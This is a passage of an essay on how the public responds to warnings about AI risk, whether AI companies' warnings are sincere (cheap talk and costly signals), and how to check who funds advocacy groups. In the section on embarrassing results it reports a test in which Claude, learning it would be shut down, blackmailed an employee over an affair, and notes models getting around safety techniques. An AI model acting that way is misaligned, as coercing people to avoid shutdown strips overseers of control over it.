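Her own evidence on nuclear power suggests that people want to hear about solutions even when they can't carry them out themselves. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European governments assured their citizens that domestic reactors were safe. Pollsters then asked people near two French power stations what they wanted to know. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public in one. Another 43% asked about accident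 prevention and the effects of radiation.

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk than smoking is, since it also threatens whole societies and no individual can stop it. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave people articles about global warming that ended either with dire consequences or with possible solutions. The dire ending increased scepticism about global warming among people who strongly believed in a just world. Witte's theory would predict roughly this result, but Feinberg and Willer thought it occurred because the idea of innocent people suffering conflicted with the readers' belief in a just world.

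*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), a much larger test by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, compared 11 ways of encouraging concern or action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one designed to arouse negative emotions did the most to make people willing to share information about the climate, but none of the 11 persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. Frightening messages about AI may also spread more easily than they lead to action. Jacob Coxon's thread reached a huge audience, but viewing a thread takes no effort, so its reach doesn't show that people acted on it.

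### Which warnings about AI people prefer

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) directly compared warnings about AI. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

The researchers used a technique called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling, thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. After 15 rounds, a typical respondent had seen each message about three times. They scored each message by how often people picked it as most or least compelling.

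Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children came second and had the most consistent scores, while those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's summary calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the result. It was the worst or second worst theme for most groups, but respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

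The method measures which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them changes minds. One of the 18 messages has to rank last even if all of them are persuasive. There was no control group, and respondents were guessing, perhaps wrongly, what would make them act. In focus groups run by the same researchers, participants cared a great deal about jobs, the most popular theme, but rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. These findings suggest that people worried about jobs may retrain instead of taking political action, such as signing a petition.

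Three messages are also a small sample for each theme. One odd sentence, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the overall score for mental health. Better-written messages about extinction might also have scored higher.

All four authors work for organisations that try to influence opinion or policy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, one is at the communications agency Blue State, and one is at a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. The think tank's *From catastrophic to concrete* presents the paper as a guide to mobilising the public. But the authors take the risk of extinction seriously, so this isn't obviously the result they wanted.

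More awkwardly, they advise campaigners to start with jobs and children, and to use the resulting pressure to get independent audits and safety testing, which would also help to prevent a catastrophe. They published this plan, but a mother who signs a petition about chatbots and children might read it differently if she knew that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction. If the petition doesn't mention this, the organisers have a hidden motive in the ordinary sense, even though the danger to children is real and nobody is making money. The script that Engagious recommended also leads from everyday harms to catastrophe, but it avoids this problem by mentioning both.

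### Does the thought of death put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations for why extinction is a weak theme. People underestimate exponential growth, so they find fast progress in AI hard to imagine. They also engage more with dangers that resemble something in their own lives. The 1983 film *The Day After* seems to be an exception because it changed opinion about nuclear war, but the researchers point out that bombed cities were still within living memory.

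Their other explanation relies on terror management theory, the theory that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview. They think a message as blunt as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, triggers these defences. They admit that this is an inference and they have no direct evidence for it in the case of AI.

The theory itself is in some doubt. In a well-known experiment from 1994, Americans who had been thinking about their own death became more favourable to a writer who praised the United States than to one who criticised it. In 2022 the Many Labs 4 project reported that 17 laboratories, with about 1,550 participants, had failed to reproduce this result. Supporters of the theory dispute how the project analysed its data. Tannenbaum and colleagues had also tested several of the theory's predictions about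 fear appeals that mention death, and found support for none of them.

The survey's own results don't fit the fear-of-death explanation well either. Weapons of mass destruction are a deadly subject, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality, which needn't remind anyone of death. A simpler explanation is that people prefer warnings about things they can picture, which would explain why messages about jobs and children did well.

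### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares argued the case for extinction risk for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

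The researchers asked respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. But respondents chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the smallest possible rise from 50% was 20 points. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer.

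The people who knew least about the arguments changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about them before, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts found the talk unconvincing, but the mention of death clearly didn't drive newcomers away.

The audience was far from typical. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 180 people came, but only 89 completed both surveys. Although the survey was anonymous, they may have given higher answers the second time because they had guessed what the speaker hoped for. The study had no control group to show how much answers shift when people just think about the question for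 an hour. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, which evaluated his own talk.

Randomised experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give better evidence that such messages change beliefs. A few headlines about existential risk made participants take that risk more seriously. Neither study shows that the messages changed what people did.

### Polls after the September warnings

The warnings by Coxon, Hubinger and others in September 2026 reached far more people than any experiment. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after Coxon resigned, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Straits Times reported that in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be bad.

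A few weeks later, an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found a similar mood, with 64% of Americans saying AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control. Around three-quarters of Democrats thought development was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

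In Britain, almost one in four people told the polling firm Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. Among those aged 18 to 34, about a third had stopped or cut down. Opinium also found that 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted development to stop altogether.

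If the usage figure is accurate, it is evidence against the theory that danger sells AI, at least to consumers. But people are unreliable when they report how often they use something, and the question itself suggested a reason. Someone who gave up a chatbot out of boredom might have liked to think she did it on principle. Company records of how much each customer used AI before and after 8 September would be much better evidence.

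Using AI less is also an odd response to the threat of extinction, because one person doing so will hardly slow a frontier developer. In Witte's terms, it could be an attempt to control the danger, like a boycott, or a way to avoid thinking about it. Perhaps people did it because it was the only thing they could do.

### Why polls can't separate warnings from incidents

Events other than the warnings may also explain these numbers. News of the Hugging Face break-in had come out over the summer, and people were also reading about lost jobs, data centres and children harmed by chatbots. The Straits Times mentions both the break-in and Hubinger's warning in its account of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and respondents could have had either in mind.

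The timing does little to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the break-in. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had a margin of error of three points, so the rise could be chance. If it was real, the break-in could still have caused it, because most people in the August Engagious focus groups had not yet heard about the break-in. Many Americans may have learned about both the incident and the warnings in the same week, or from the same article.

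A break-in also makes a warning easier to believe, and a warning sends journalists back to the break-in. Comparing people who heard the warnings with people who didn't wouldn't separate their effects, since people who follow AI news probably differed from everyone else to begin with. A researcher could learn more by randomly showing people an account of the break-in, a warning, both or neither. That would measure the effect of each in an experiment, but not how much each contributed in September.

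### Worry is not the same as priority

Much of the fear predated the September warnings. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't name it among their top two issues. About 2% thought extinction likely and did name AI, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, about one in 18 named AI. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but thinking extinction likely apparently made hardly any difference to whether a voter treated AI as a leading issue.

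It is still too strong to say that voters don't care about AI, since a voter could rank it third, behind the cost of living and health care. The question about extinction also may not have mentioned a date, and someone who expects extinction in 300 years has little reason to vote on it now. Some people also tell pollsters that a disaster is likely when they haven't thought about it before and don't plan to again.

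A feeling of powerlessness may also explain part of the gap. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks taking his job, and he mentioned *The Terminator*. He said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A voter who feels this way might reasonably choose an issue on which he thinks politicians can achieve something.

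Poll results also depend on how the question is asked. When the Associated Press and NORC asked how important it was to keep AI under human control, respondents could answer "extremely" without giving anything up, and about as many gave that answer about protecting workers. The Argument made voters choose only two issues, which is closer to what they do at an election. Campaigners who quote the first kind of figure to a politician are telling the truth, but the second kind is a better guide to how many votes are at stake.

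There seems to be no comparable ranking from after September, so AI may have risen since. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll for The Argument, worried that only a crisis would move AI up voters' lists. The Engagious tests give his view some support, since conservatives changed their minds only after hearing about the break-in.

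## What would show that a warning is sincere

Polls and experiments can show whether people believe a warning, but not whether the speaker does. Nobody can observe what Dario Amodei thinks about AI, but listeners can ask how likely he would be to say the same thing if he didn't believe it. A warning is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere speaker would be less likely to give it than a sincere one.

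### What talk alone can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. A warning posted on X is close to cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that how much a listener can learn from such statements depends on how far the speaker's aims differ from the listener's. They reject both some economists' assumption that nobody can learn anything from cheap talk and others' assumption that it generally leads to good outcomes.

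*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) uses a mathematical model to examine when people can believe someone who wants to influence them. Suppose an engineer knows how risky an AI model is on a scale from 0 to 100. The public initially considers every score equally likely and will worry as much as it thinks the facts justify. The engineer wants people to worry 10 points more than the true risk justifies. If they believed any number he gave, he would add 10 to the true one. They know this, so they don't believe his numbers.

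He can still tell the public whether the risk is low or high. If "low" means a score below 30, the public's best guess is 15 when he says "low" and 65 when he says "high". If the true score is 20, he wants a worry level of 30. That is much closer to 15 than to 65, so he truthfully says "low". Exaggerating would cause more alarm than he wants. A more biased engineer can convey less, and if he wants 25 or more points of extra worry, nothing he says is credible.

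An executive who always gains from more alarm therefore can't inform anyone just by talking. But AI companies probably don't want unlimited alarm, since a terrified public might demand a ban. Their warnings may therefore contain some rough information, and a figure like Amodei's 25% is better read as "high" than as a measurement. *Cheap Talk*, an entry in the New Palgrave economics dictionary, suggests other ways to learn more from a biased expert, such as asking more experts or signing a contract with the first one.

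### Why cost alone is not enough

A costly signal is an act that would demand too much of a speaker who didn't believe the message. The idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which is about what employers learn from a job applicant's education.

In his example, an employer can't tell talented workers, who produce 2 units of value, from less productive ones, who produce 1. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but a degree costs talented workers 0.75 and the others 1.5. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to everyone else, the extra 1 in pay exceeds the cost of a degree only for talented workers. Only they get degrees, so the employer can tell the two groups apart.

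If a degree were equally hard for everyone to get, more and less able workers would make the same choice about getting one, and employers would learn nothing from it. Similarly, a $10 million advertising campaign about the dangers of AI doesn't show that a company is sincere, because a company that only wanted publicity would be just as willing to pay for it. Delaying a product could show sincerity, at least in theory, because a company that thinks its product could cause a disaster has less to lose from a delay than one that thinks it is harmless.

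### An example with invented figures

Suppose a listener thinks an AI company is equally likely to believe its own warning or to be using it merely as promotion. Suppose also that a sincere company would issue the warning with probability 0.9 and a promotional one with probability 0.6 (all these figures are invented). Once the company issues the warning, the odds that it is sincere are 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 1. The warning therefore raises the chance that the company is sincere only modestly, from 50% to 60%.

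The company then backs a binding law that would delay its own product. A sincere company has a 30% chance of doing this and a promotional one has a 5% chance, so the act is six times as likely from a sincere company. It raises the probability that the company is sincere from 60% to 90%. If the company had not backed the law, that probability would have fallen only to 52.5%, because most sincere companies in the example don't back it either.

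Multiplying the odds like this assumes that the two acts are independent for a given kind of company. They may not be, because a promotional company that has already warned the public might back the law to keep its story consistent. If that raised its probability of backing the law from 0.05 to 0.2, the final figure would be only 69%.

Sincerity concerns only what the company believes, and sincere people are often wrong. A 90% chance that a warning is sincere therefore doesn't make it 90% likely to be true.

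### Withheld models

In 2022 Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released a similar product. In 2023 CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied the theory of costly signals to AI and counted the delay as such a signal, because Anthropic gave up an early lead it could never get back. A company that cared only about customers should have found that harder to do. But Anthropic couldn't have known in 2022 how popular ChatGPT would become, so it probably expected to lose less than it did.

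A company might also withhold a model because it lacks the chips to serve millions of users, and citing danger sounds better than citing expense. Anthropic acknowledged in its share filing that without enough computing power it might be unable to "adequately serve our customers", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A shortage could also explain why it withheld Mythos in April 2026. That suspicion would weaken if the company kept a restriction after acquiring plenty of chips.

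*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem fakeability: how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. It also raises the question of how a signal's meaning changes once people have an incentive to send it. Such a change may already be happening as companies withhold models. According to CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), which summarises an article in *TIME*, leading companies increasingly restrict access to their most capable systems. If restricting access brings admiring coverage, companies that want publicity will do it too.

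### Spending on safety research

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). That seems little for a company whose chief executive puts the chance of disaster as high as one in four. But CBS News reported in 2025 that about 60 research teams at Anthropic were working on threats, safeguards and the economic effects of AI, which seems like a lot.

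Neither figure shows how much Anthropic gives up for safety. A share of computing power may understate the effort because some safety research needs skilled people more than chips, and the 60 teams include some that were studying the economy. Anthropic didn't disclose its total spending on safety in the draft prospectus that Wang and Soni describe.

Safety research can also pay for itself. Businesses want models that follow instructions, and Anthropic told investors it believed that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. If that is right, a company that did not fear human extinction would do much of the same research.

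Another rival explanation is that warnings help a company recruit people its rivals can't hire. Mikhail Samin argues in a series of forum posts, *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, that Anthropic says what attracts people worried about AI, and that dozens of them help make its models more capable, which they would refuse to do at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But these recruits know the field and can question their future colleagues before they join, so they would be harder to fool than the public. Their willingness to join is therefore some evidence that the concern inside the company is real.

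### Embarrassing results

In one test, Anthropic gave Claude access to the email of an invented company. Claude found messages showing that staff planned to shut it down and that an employee named Kyle was having an affair. It threatened to send evidence of the affair to the company's board unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. The Ukrainian outlet Delo.ua describes the test in *CEO Anthropic раскрыл риски ИИ и подходы к безопасному использованию моделей*, drawing on an American television interview with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei.

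A company that only wanted to look safe had good reason not to publish that its own model resorted to blackmail in a test. But Anthropic might also have expected the result to impress people, because a model that can plan blackmail seems clever. Most of the other companies' models it tested also resorted to blackmail, so Anthropic shared the embarrassment with those companies.

Results are harder to explain as promotion when they make a product look weak or an earlier warning look exaggerated. In 2019, OpenAI admitted that it had seen no strong evidence of anyone misusing GPT-2. That admission is a better example than the blackmail test, though far fewer people have heard of it.

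### Resignations

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he understood that refusing could cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept the shares, but his refusal is still equally strong evidence that he was sincere, because its strength depends on what he expected to lose. Coxon's sacrifice is harder to value because he left before his Anthropic shares had vested and nobody has said how many there were.

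Kokotajlo became well known after resigning, through *AI 2027*, a forecast he co-wrote about superintelligence. A sceptic can reply that a dramatic resignation is a good way to start a career as an author or campaigner. But most people who leave a technology company don't get that attention, and he could hardly have counted on it when he risked the shares. Someone who announces a book deal the same week they resign would deserve more suspicion.

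A resignation is also evidence only about the person who resigns, not about the company. Kokotajlo's colleagues may have stayed because they were less worried, because they thought they could do more good inside, or because they needed the income. His resignation from OpenAI gives no reason to think Sam Altman was sincere.

### Support for binding rules

In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic's conditions were agreement among companies around the world and a way to enforce it. Amodei called for a slowdown again in September, and Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later.

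An offer with conditions like these commits a company to little unless others accept it. A company whose warnings were only promotion could make the offer expecting that rivals would never accept, but a sincere company might insist on the same conditions, because slowing down alone could hand the lead to a less careful rival. The offer is therefore weak evidence either way. How Anthropic acted if its rivals did agree would be much stronger evidence.

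The imaginary law in the worked example would have delayed the company's own product. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. Supporting it took some courage when other companies were fighting it, but it was a much smaller sacrifice than a delay would have been.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Insincere public warnings usually carry little penalty, but investors can sue over false statements or omissions in a prospectus, so the document might seem a good test of what the company believes.

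Commentators wondered beforehand how lawyers would address extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) attempted a draft. The State of AI, a little-known website, predicted that Anthropic would describe the danger in business terms such as regulation, reputation and liability.

The prediction was largely right. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did warn of existential risks to humanity and acknowledged that people "within our organization" shared this concern. But Anthropic usually went on to explain how an accident would affect the company. For example, if its models improved too fast for its safety measures, this could lead to "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". "Could" is also much vaguer than the odds of 10% to 25% that, according to Nolan, Amodei gives in public.

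The softer wording doesn't show that Amodei exaggerates in public, because a prospectus is meant to tell investors how they might lose money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it leaves out most of what the public would want to know and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

The disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic is sincere either. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a danger, but they are unlikely to sue because a predicted catastrophe didn't happen. Amodei and Hubinger had also talked publicly about extinction, so leaving it out would have invited questions. A company that was using warnings as promotion and had the same public record would almost certainly have included the passage too.

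The length of Anthropic's list of risks is not good evidence of fear either. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's filing with 15,600 in Meta's. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, though few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share sales, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks.

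Anthropic's specific statements of fact are better evidence of a real problem than the sentence about humanity, because an investor could later prove them false. Anthropic wrote that its models do more and more of its research, including safety research. It also wrote that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result". Anthropic had little to gain by inventing these admissions.

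If danger sells AI to investors, we would expect Anthropic to have emphasised it in the document that offered them shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound like a normal company. In their letter to shareholders, however, the founders do connect danger with power, writing of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". This is a mild version of the sales pitch that critics describe.

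The warnings don't seem to have hurt Anthropic much, whatever it intended by them. The Paypers reported that its shares closed 17.1% above the offer price on their first day. Prospective buyers had lowered their estimates of the company's value in the preceding weeks, but that followed a briefing on its finances and a fall in technology stocks.

The share sale also made publicity legally riskier. Federal rules restrict what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares, and Anthropic cited them when it declined to answer questions for the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). If Anthropic had planned Hubinger's post as an advertisement for its stock, it would have risked trouble with the regulator, so a deliberate stunt is less likely, though still possible.

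### Mixed motives and self-deception

The worked example allows for only two kinds of company, and most real companies probably fit neither. An executive can fear AI and also enjoy the attention his fear brings, and he may not notice the second motive. Spence pointed out that a student who gets a degree "need not think of himself as signaling", and an executive whose warnings impress recruits may likewise give more of them without deciding to. Motives can also differ within a company. For example, a researcher may write a warning out of fear, and a colleague in marketing may be glad to publish it because it attracts attention.

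People who warn about AI can have mixed motives, so a useful test of sincerity is what they do when those motives conflict. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the American government every lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a national security risk. An analysis published by Fudan University describes Anthropic's limits on military use as a way to build a reputation for responsibility. The limits may have done that, but Anthropic also lost the federal government as a customer because of them, so the refusal is good evidence that the company cares about these uses of AI. It is little evidence of whether the company fears extinction.

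Anthropic amended its core safety principle as competition grew. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* also gives her view that the company had always paid too little attention to the harm chatbots do now. A sincere company might have made the same change if it thought that keeping the principle would let careless rivals win. Whether or not Anthropic was sincere, outsiders now have less reason to rely on its other voluntary promises.

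Self-deception is even harder to detect. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves partly because it helps them deceive others. A self-deceived executive really holds the belief and would give up money for it, so he would pass any test based on cost.

Amodei is perhaps less likely to deceive himself about the danger, since few people want to think that their work could kill their children. It is more comfortable to believe that the danger is real but that his own company is the best one to handle it. Samin thinks Anthropic's part in the race makes a catastrophe more likely and would bring it sooner. If Samin is right, Amodei could be entirely sincere about the danger and still be wrong that Anthropic is the best company to handle it, which is the belief that has made him rich.

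## How to tell an advocacy group from a vendor

Nobody can look up whether Dario Amodei is sincere, but anyone can look up who controls Anthropic and what its lobbyists are working on. Such records help a reader judge whether a frightening message about AI comes from an advocacy group, which sells no related product, or from a vendor, which earns more when people are worried. The search has six steps and takes about an hour:

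1. Identify the legal body behind the message.
2. Find out who funds it and who governs it.
3. Write down what the message asks people to do, such as buy, invest, donate, vote or support a rule.
4. Work out who gains if they do it.
5. Check whether the group has ever opposed its funders' interests.
6. Check the factual claim with a source that doesn't share the interest.

The first five steps are about who is giving the warning, and step six is about the danger itself. A warning can be true no matter who profits from it, so a reader who has ten minutes instead of an hour should skip to step six.

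### Finding the legal body

A campaign's public name is often only a brand, and its registered name is usually in the website's small print, on the donation page or in the privacy policy. The British group Pull the Plug, for example, published the article in which Jones accused technology executives of criti-hype. The article's page has a donation link and a march sign-up form but doesn't name a company or charity. This omission isn't a sign of wrongdoing. British data protection law requires organisations that collect personal details to identify themselves, so the privacy policy is the next place to look.

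Once readers have an organisation's name, they can search official registers. Companies House, the British company register, lists a company's directors and anyone who controls more than a quarter of its shares or votes. The Charity Commission lists the trustees of charities in England and Wales. Both are free. In the United States, the IRS, the federal tax authority, has a searchable list of tax-exempt organisations, and each state registers its own companies.

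Some states reveal very little about who owns a company. Delaware, where many American companies register, doesn't publish owners' names. Birnbaum (2026) reports on a Campaign Legal Center complaint alleging that two super PACs financed by Leading the Future sent over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. A reader whose search ends at such a company should record "unknown" rather than guess.

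### Following the money

Most American nonprofits file an annual tax return called Form 990, which anyone can read on ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer. The form lists income, spending, the highest salaries and grants to other organisations. Nonprofits also have to report loans to their officers and business deals with officers or their families, according to ProPublica's entry for one medical charity, *Pacific Neuroscience Institute Foundation*.

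A nonprofit's tax return usually doesn't show the public who gave it money. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, the main exceptions are private foundations and political organisations such as super PACs. A public charity names its larger donors to the IRS, which keeps the names confidential. A 501(c)(4) group such as Public First Action doesn't have to name them even to the IRS. Inside Political Law (2020) reported that trade associations have the same exemption, though both kinds of group must keep the names in case the IRS examines them.

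Checking givers' returns often helps, because grantmaking charities list the organisations they support. A gift that is not visible in the recipient's return may appear there. This works less well for donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. The charity's return lists the grant but not the person who recommended it. The research group Epoch AI discloses this information voluntarily. Its *Funders* page lists a gift of $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn in January 2025 and notes that it came through such a fund.

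Tax returns are also slow to appear. A nonprofit whose financial year ends in December has until the following May to file, and can extend this to November. The return covering a gift made in January 2025 might not appear until November 2026, after the US midterm elections. British companies and charities must file within nine or ten months of their year end, and small companies can omit much of the detail.

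Super PACs report much sooner and must name anyone who gives more than $200. But donations from the last weeks before an election appear only after it, and the donor may be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. Election filings alone can also make one side look much poorer than it is. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* reported that the three super PACs linked to Public First Action had only about $1.8 million in cash between them, while Leading the Future had $31 million at the end of June. But Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the three, said at about the same time that it had raised over $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

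"Anthropic money" in election records can also mean donations from the company or from its employees. The company gave $40 million to Public First Action. Its employees fund a separate committee, AnthroPAC, and can each give it up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Transformer, a news outlet that tracks these donations, counted 384 contributions to AnthroPAC worth $360,074 and six to Public First worth $3.15 million. It cautions that filers sometimes list the wrong employer.

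Organisations that lobby EU institutions describe their finances in the EU Transparency Register. A campaign group has to name a donor only if the donor gave more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the group's budget. Organisations write their own entries, and the register's officials check only some of them.

### What the message asks for, and who gains

Writing down what a message asks readers to do makes it harder to confuse marketing with advocacy. The same frightening paragraph can lead to "buy our scanner" or "call your senator." Some messages make several requests, which are best listed separately because different people may gain from each.

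Lobbying filings can help show whether a company asks officials for the same things it asks of the public. American companies file them within 20 days of the end of each quarter and list their spending, the bills they discussed and the offices they contacted. They don't have to disclose which side they took on a bill.

Lobbying totals can also depend on how spending is counted. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the companies' own figures for July to September 2026 as $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. These add up to $5.79 million, but a watchdog group counted about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting. Nvidia used a definition of lobbying from the tax code and the other two used the one in the lobbying law, so it is uncertain whether Nvidia outspent Anthropic.

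It is hard to check whether an influencer has been paid. The US Federal Trade Commission requires people who recommend a product to disclose payments from the seller, or any other connection that the audience wouldn't expect. But there is no public list of these deals, so viewers depend on influencers to disclose them. The rules also apply only to products, so a video that warns about AI may have been paid for even if it doesn't disclose a payment.

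For step four, it helps to imagine that people take the warning seriously but get their protection from somebody else. A security company earns nothing if the people it frightened buy a rival's scanner, but an advocacy group still gets most of what it wanted if they support a law that another group drafted. The group's staff may gain too, because alarm brings in donations, but they don't need each listener to become a customer.

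### Checking the sender's record and the claim

No single register covers step five, but readers can compare a group's press releases and testimony with its funders' positions. In California, the official analyses of bills also list who supported and opposed them. One example of the kind of evidence to look for is that Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT for Teens its "Unacceptable Risk" rating even though the industry partly funds the institute that did the testing.

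A reader learns less from finding no disagreement between a group and its funders than from finding some. A new group may not have had occasion to disagree, and people mostly donate to campaigns they already support. But a group can also stage a disagreement over something that matters little to its funder.

Step six requires a source with different interests, such as a government laboratory, a competitor or a customer who has tried the product. But several sources can share a funder. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, funds both Epoch AI and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. It is also the main funder of the outlet Transformer, which discloses this in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. If all three agree, they may well be right, but a reader worried about Coefficient's influence still lacks an independent opinion.

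### A frontier developer: Anthropic

On 21 July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced its second gift of $20 million to Public First Action and warned that, in the wrong hands, models like Mythos could threaten systems from hospitals to the energy grid.

Anthropic PBC is legally a public benefit corporation, not a charity. This type of company has to consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders' profits.

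In July, readers could have learned little more from official filings about who controlled Anthropic, because the company had submitted its draft prospectus confidentially on 1 June and the public version appeared almost five months later. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a company whose members are the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a trust run by five people with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the board. But Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

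In its announcement, Anthropic asked governments to require safety tests and independent evaluations, fine companies that break the rules, and give themselves the power to block models that could cause a catastrophe. It also asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), but it didn't ask anyone to buy anything.

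These requests would affect Anthropic's business in different ways. A power to block dangerous models could stop its own products as easily as a rival's. Export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and limits on distillation would make Claude harder to copy. Anthropic may favour both for the security reasons it gives, but they are also commercially useful. Its claim to have written the "strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker" is self-promotion.

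Anthropic's lobbying partly matches the July announcement. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards among the topics in the company's second-quarter filing. According to Infobae, its next filing also covered a bill to make data centre companies pay electricity costs that households now bear. The announcement hadn't mentioned electricity costs, and the filing wouldn't show whether Anthropic supported or opposed the bill.

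Anthropic has opposed a funder at least once, when it campaigned against the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that Amazon, one of its large shareholders, had lobbied for. Anthropic also gave up federal business by restricting military use of its models, and the resulting court case is unresolved. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that in September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a security risk.

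The AI Security Institute provides the best outside check on the factual claim. Its tests confirmed that Mythos was unusually good at attacking networks, at least poorly defended ones, but they can't confirm that Anthropic's preferred laws would help. Anthropic is therefore both a vendor and an advocate, and a reader should judge its requests one by one.

### A protest group: PauseAI

PauseAI wants governments to stop development of the most powerful AI systems until it is safe to continue. Its *Legal Information* gives the registration number of a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, and names its three board members. PauseAI US is a separate American charity, so a reader who searches only American tax returns will miss the Dutch foundation.

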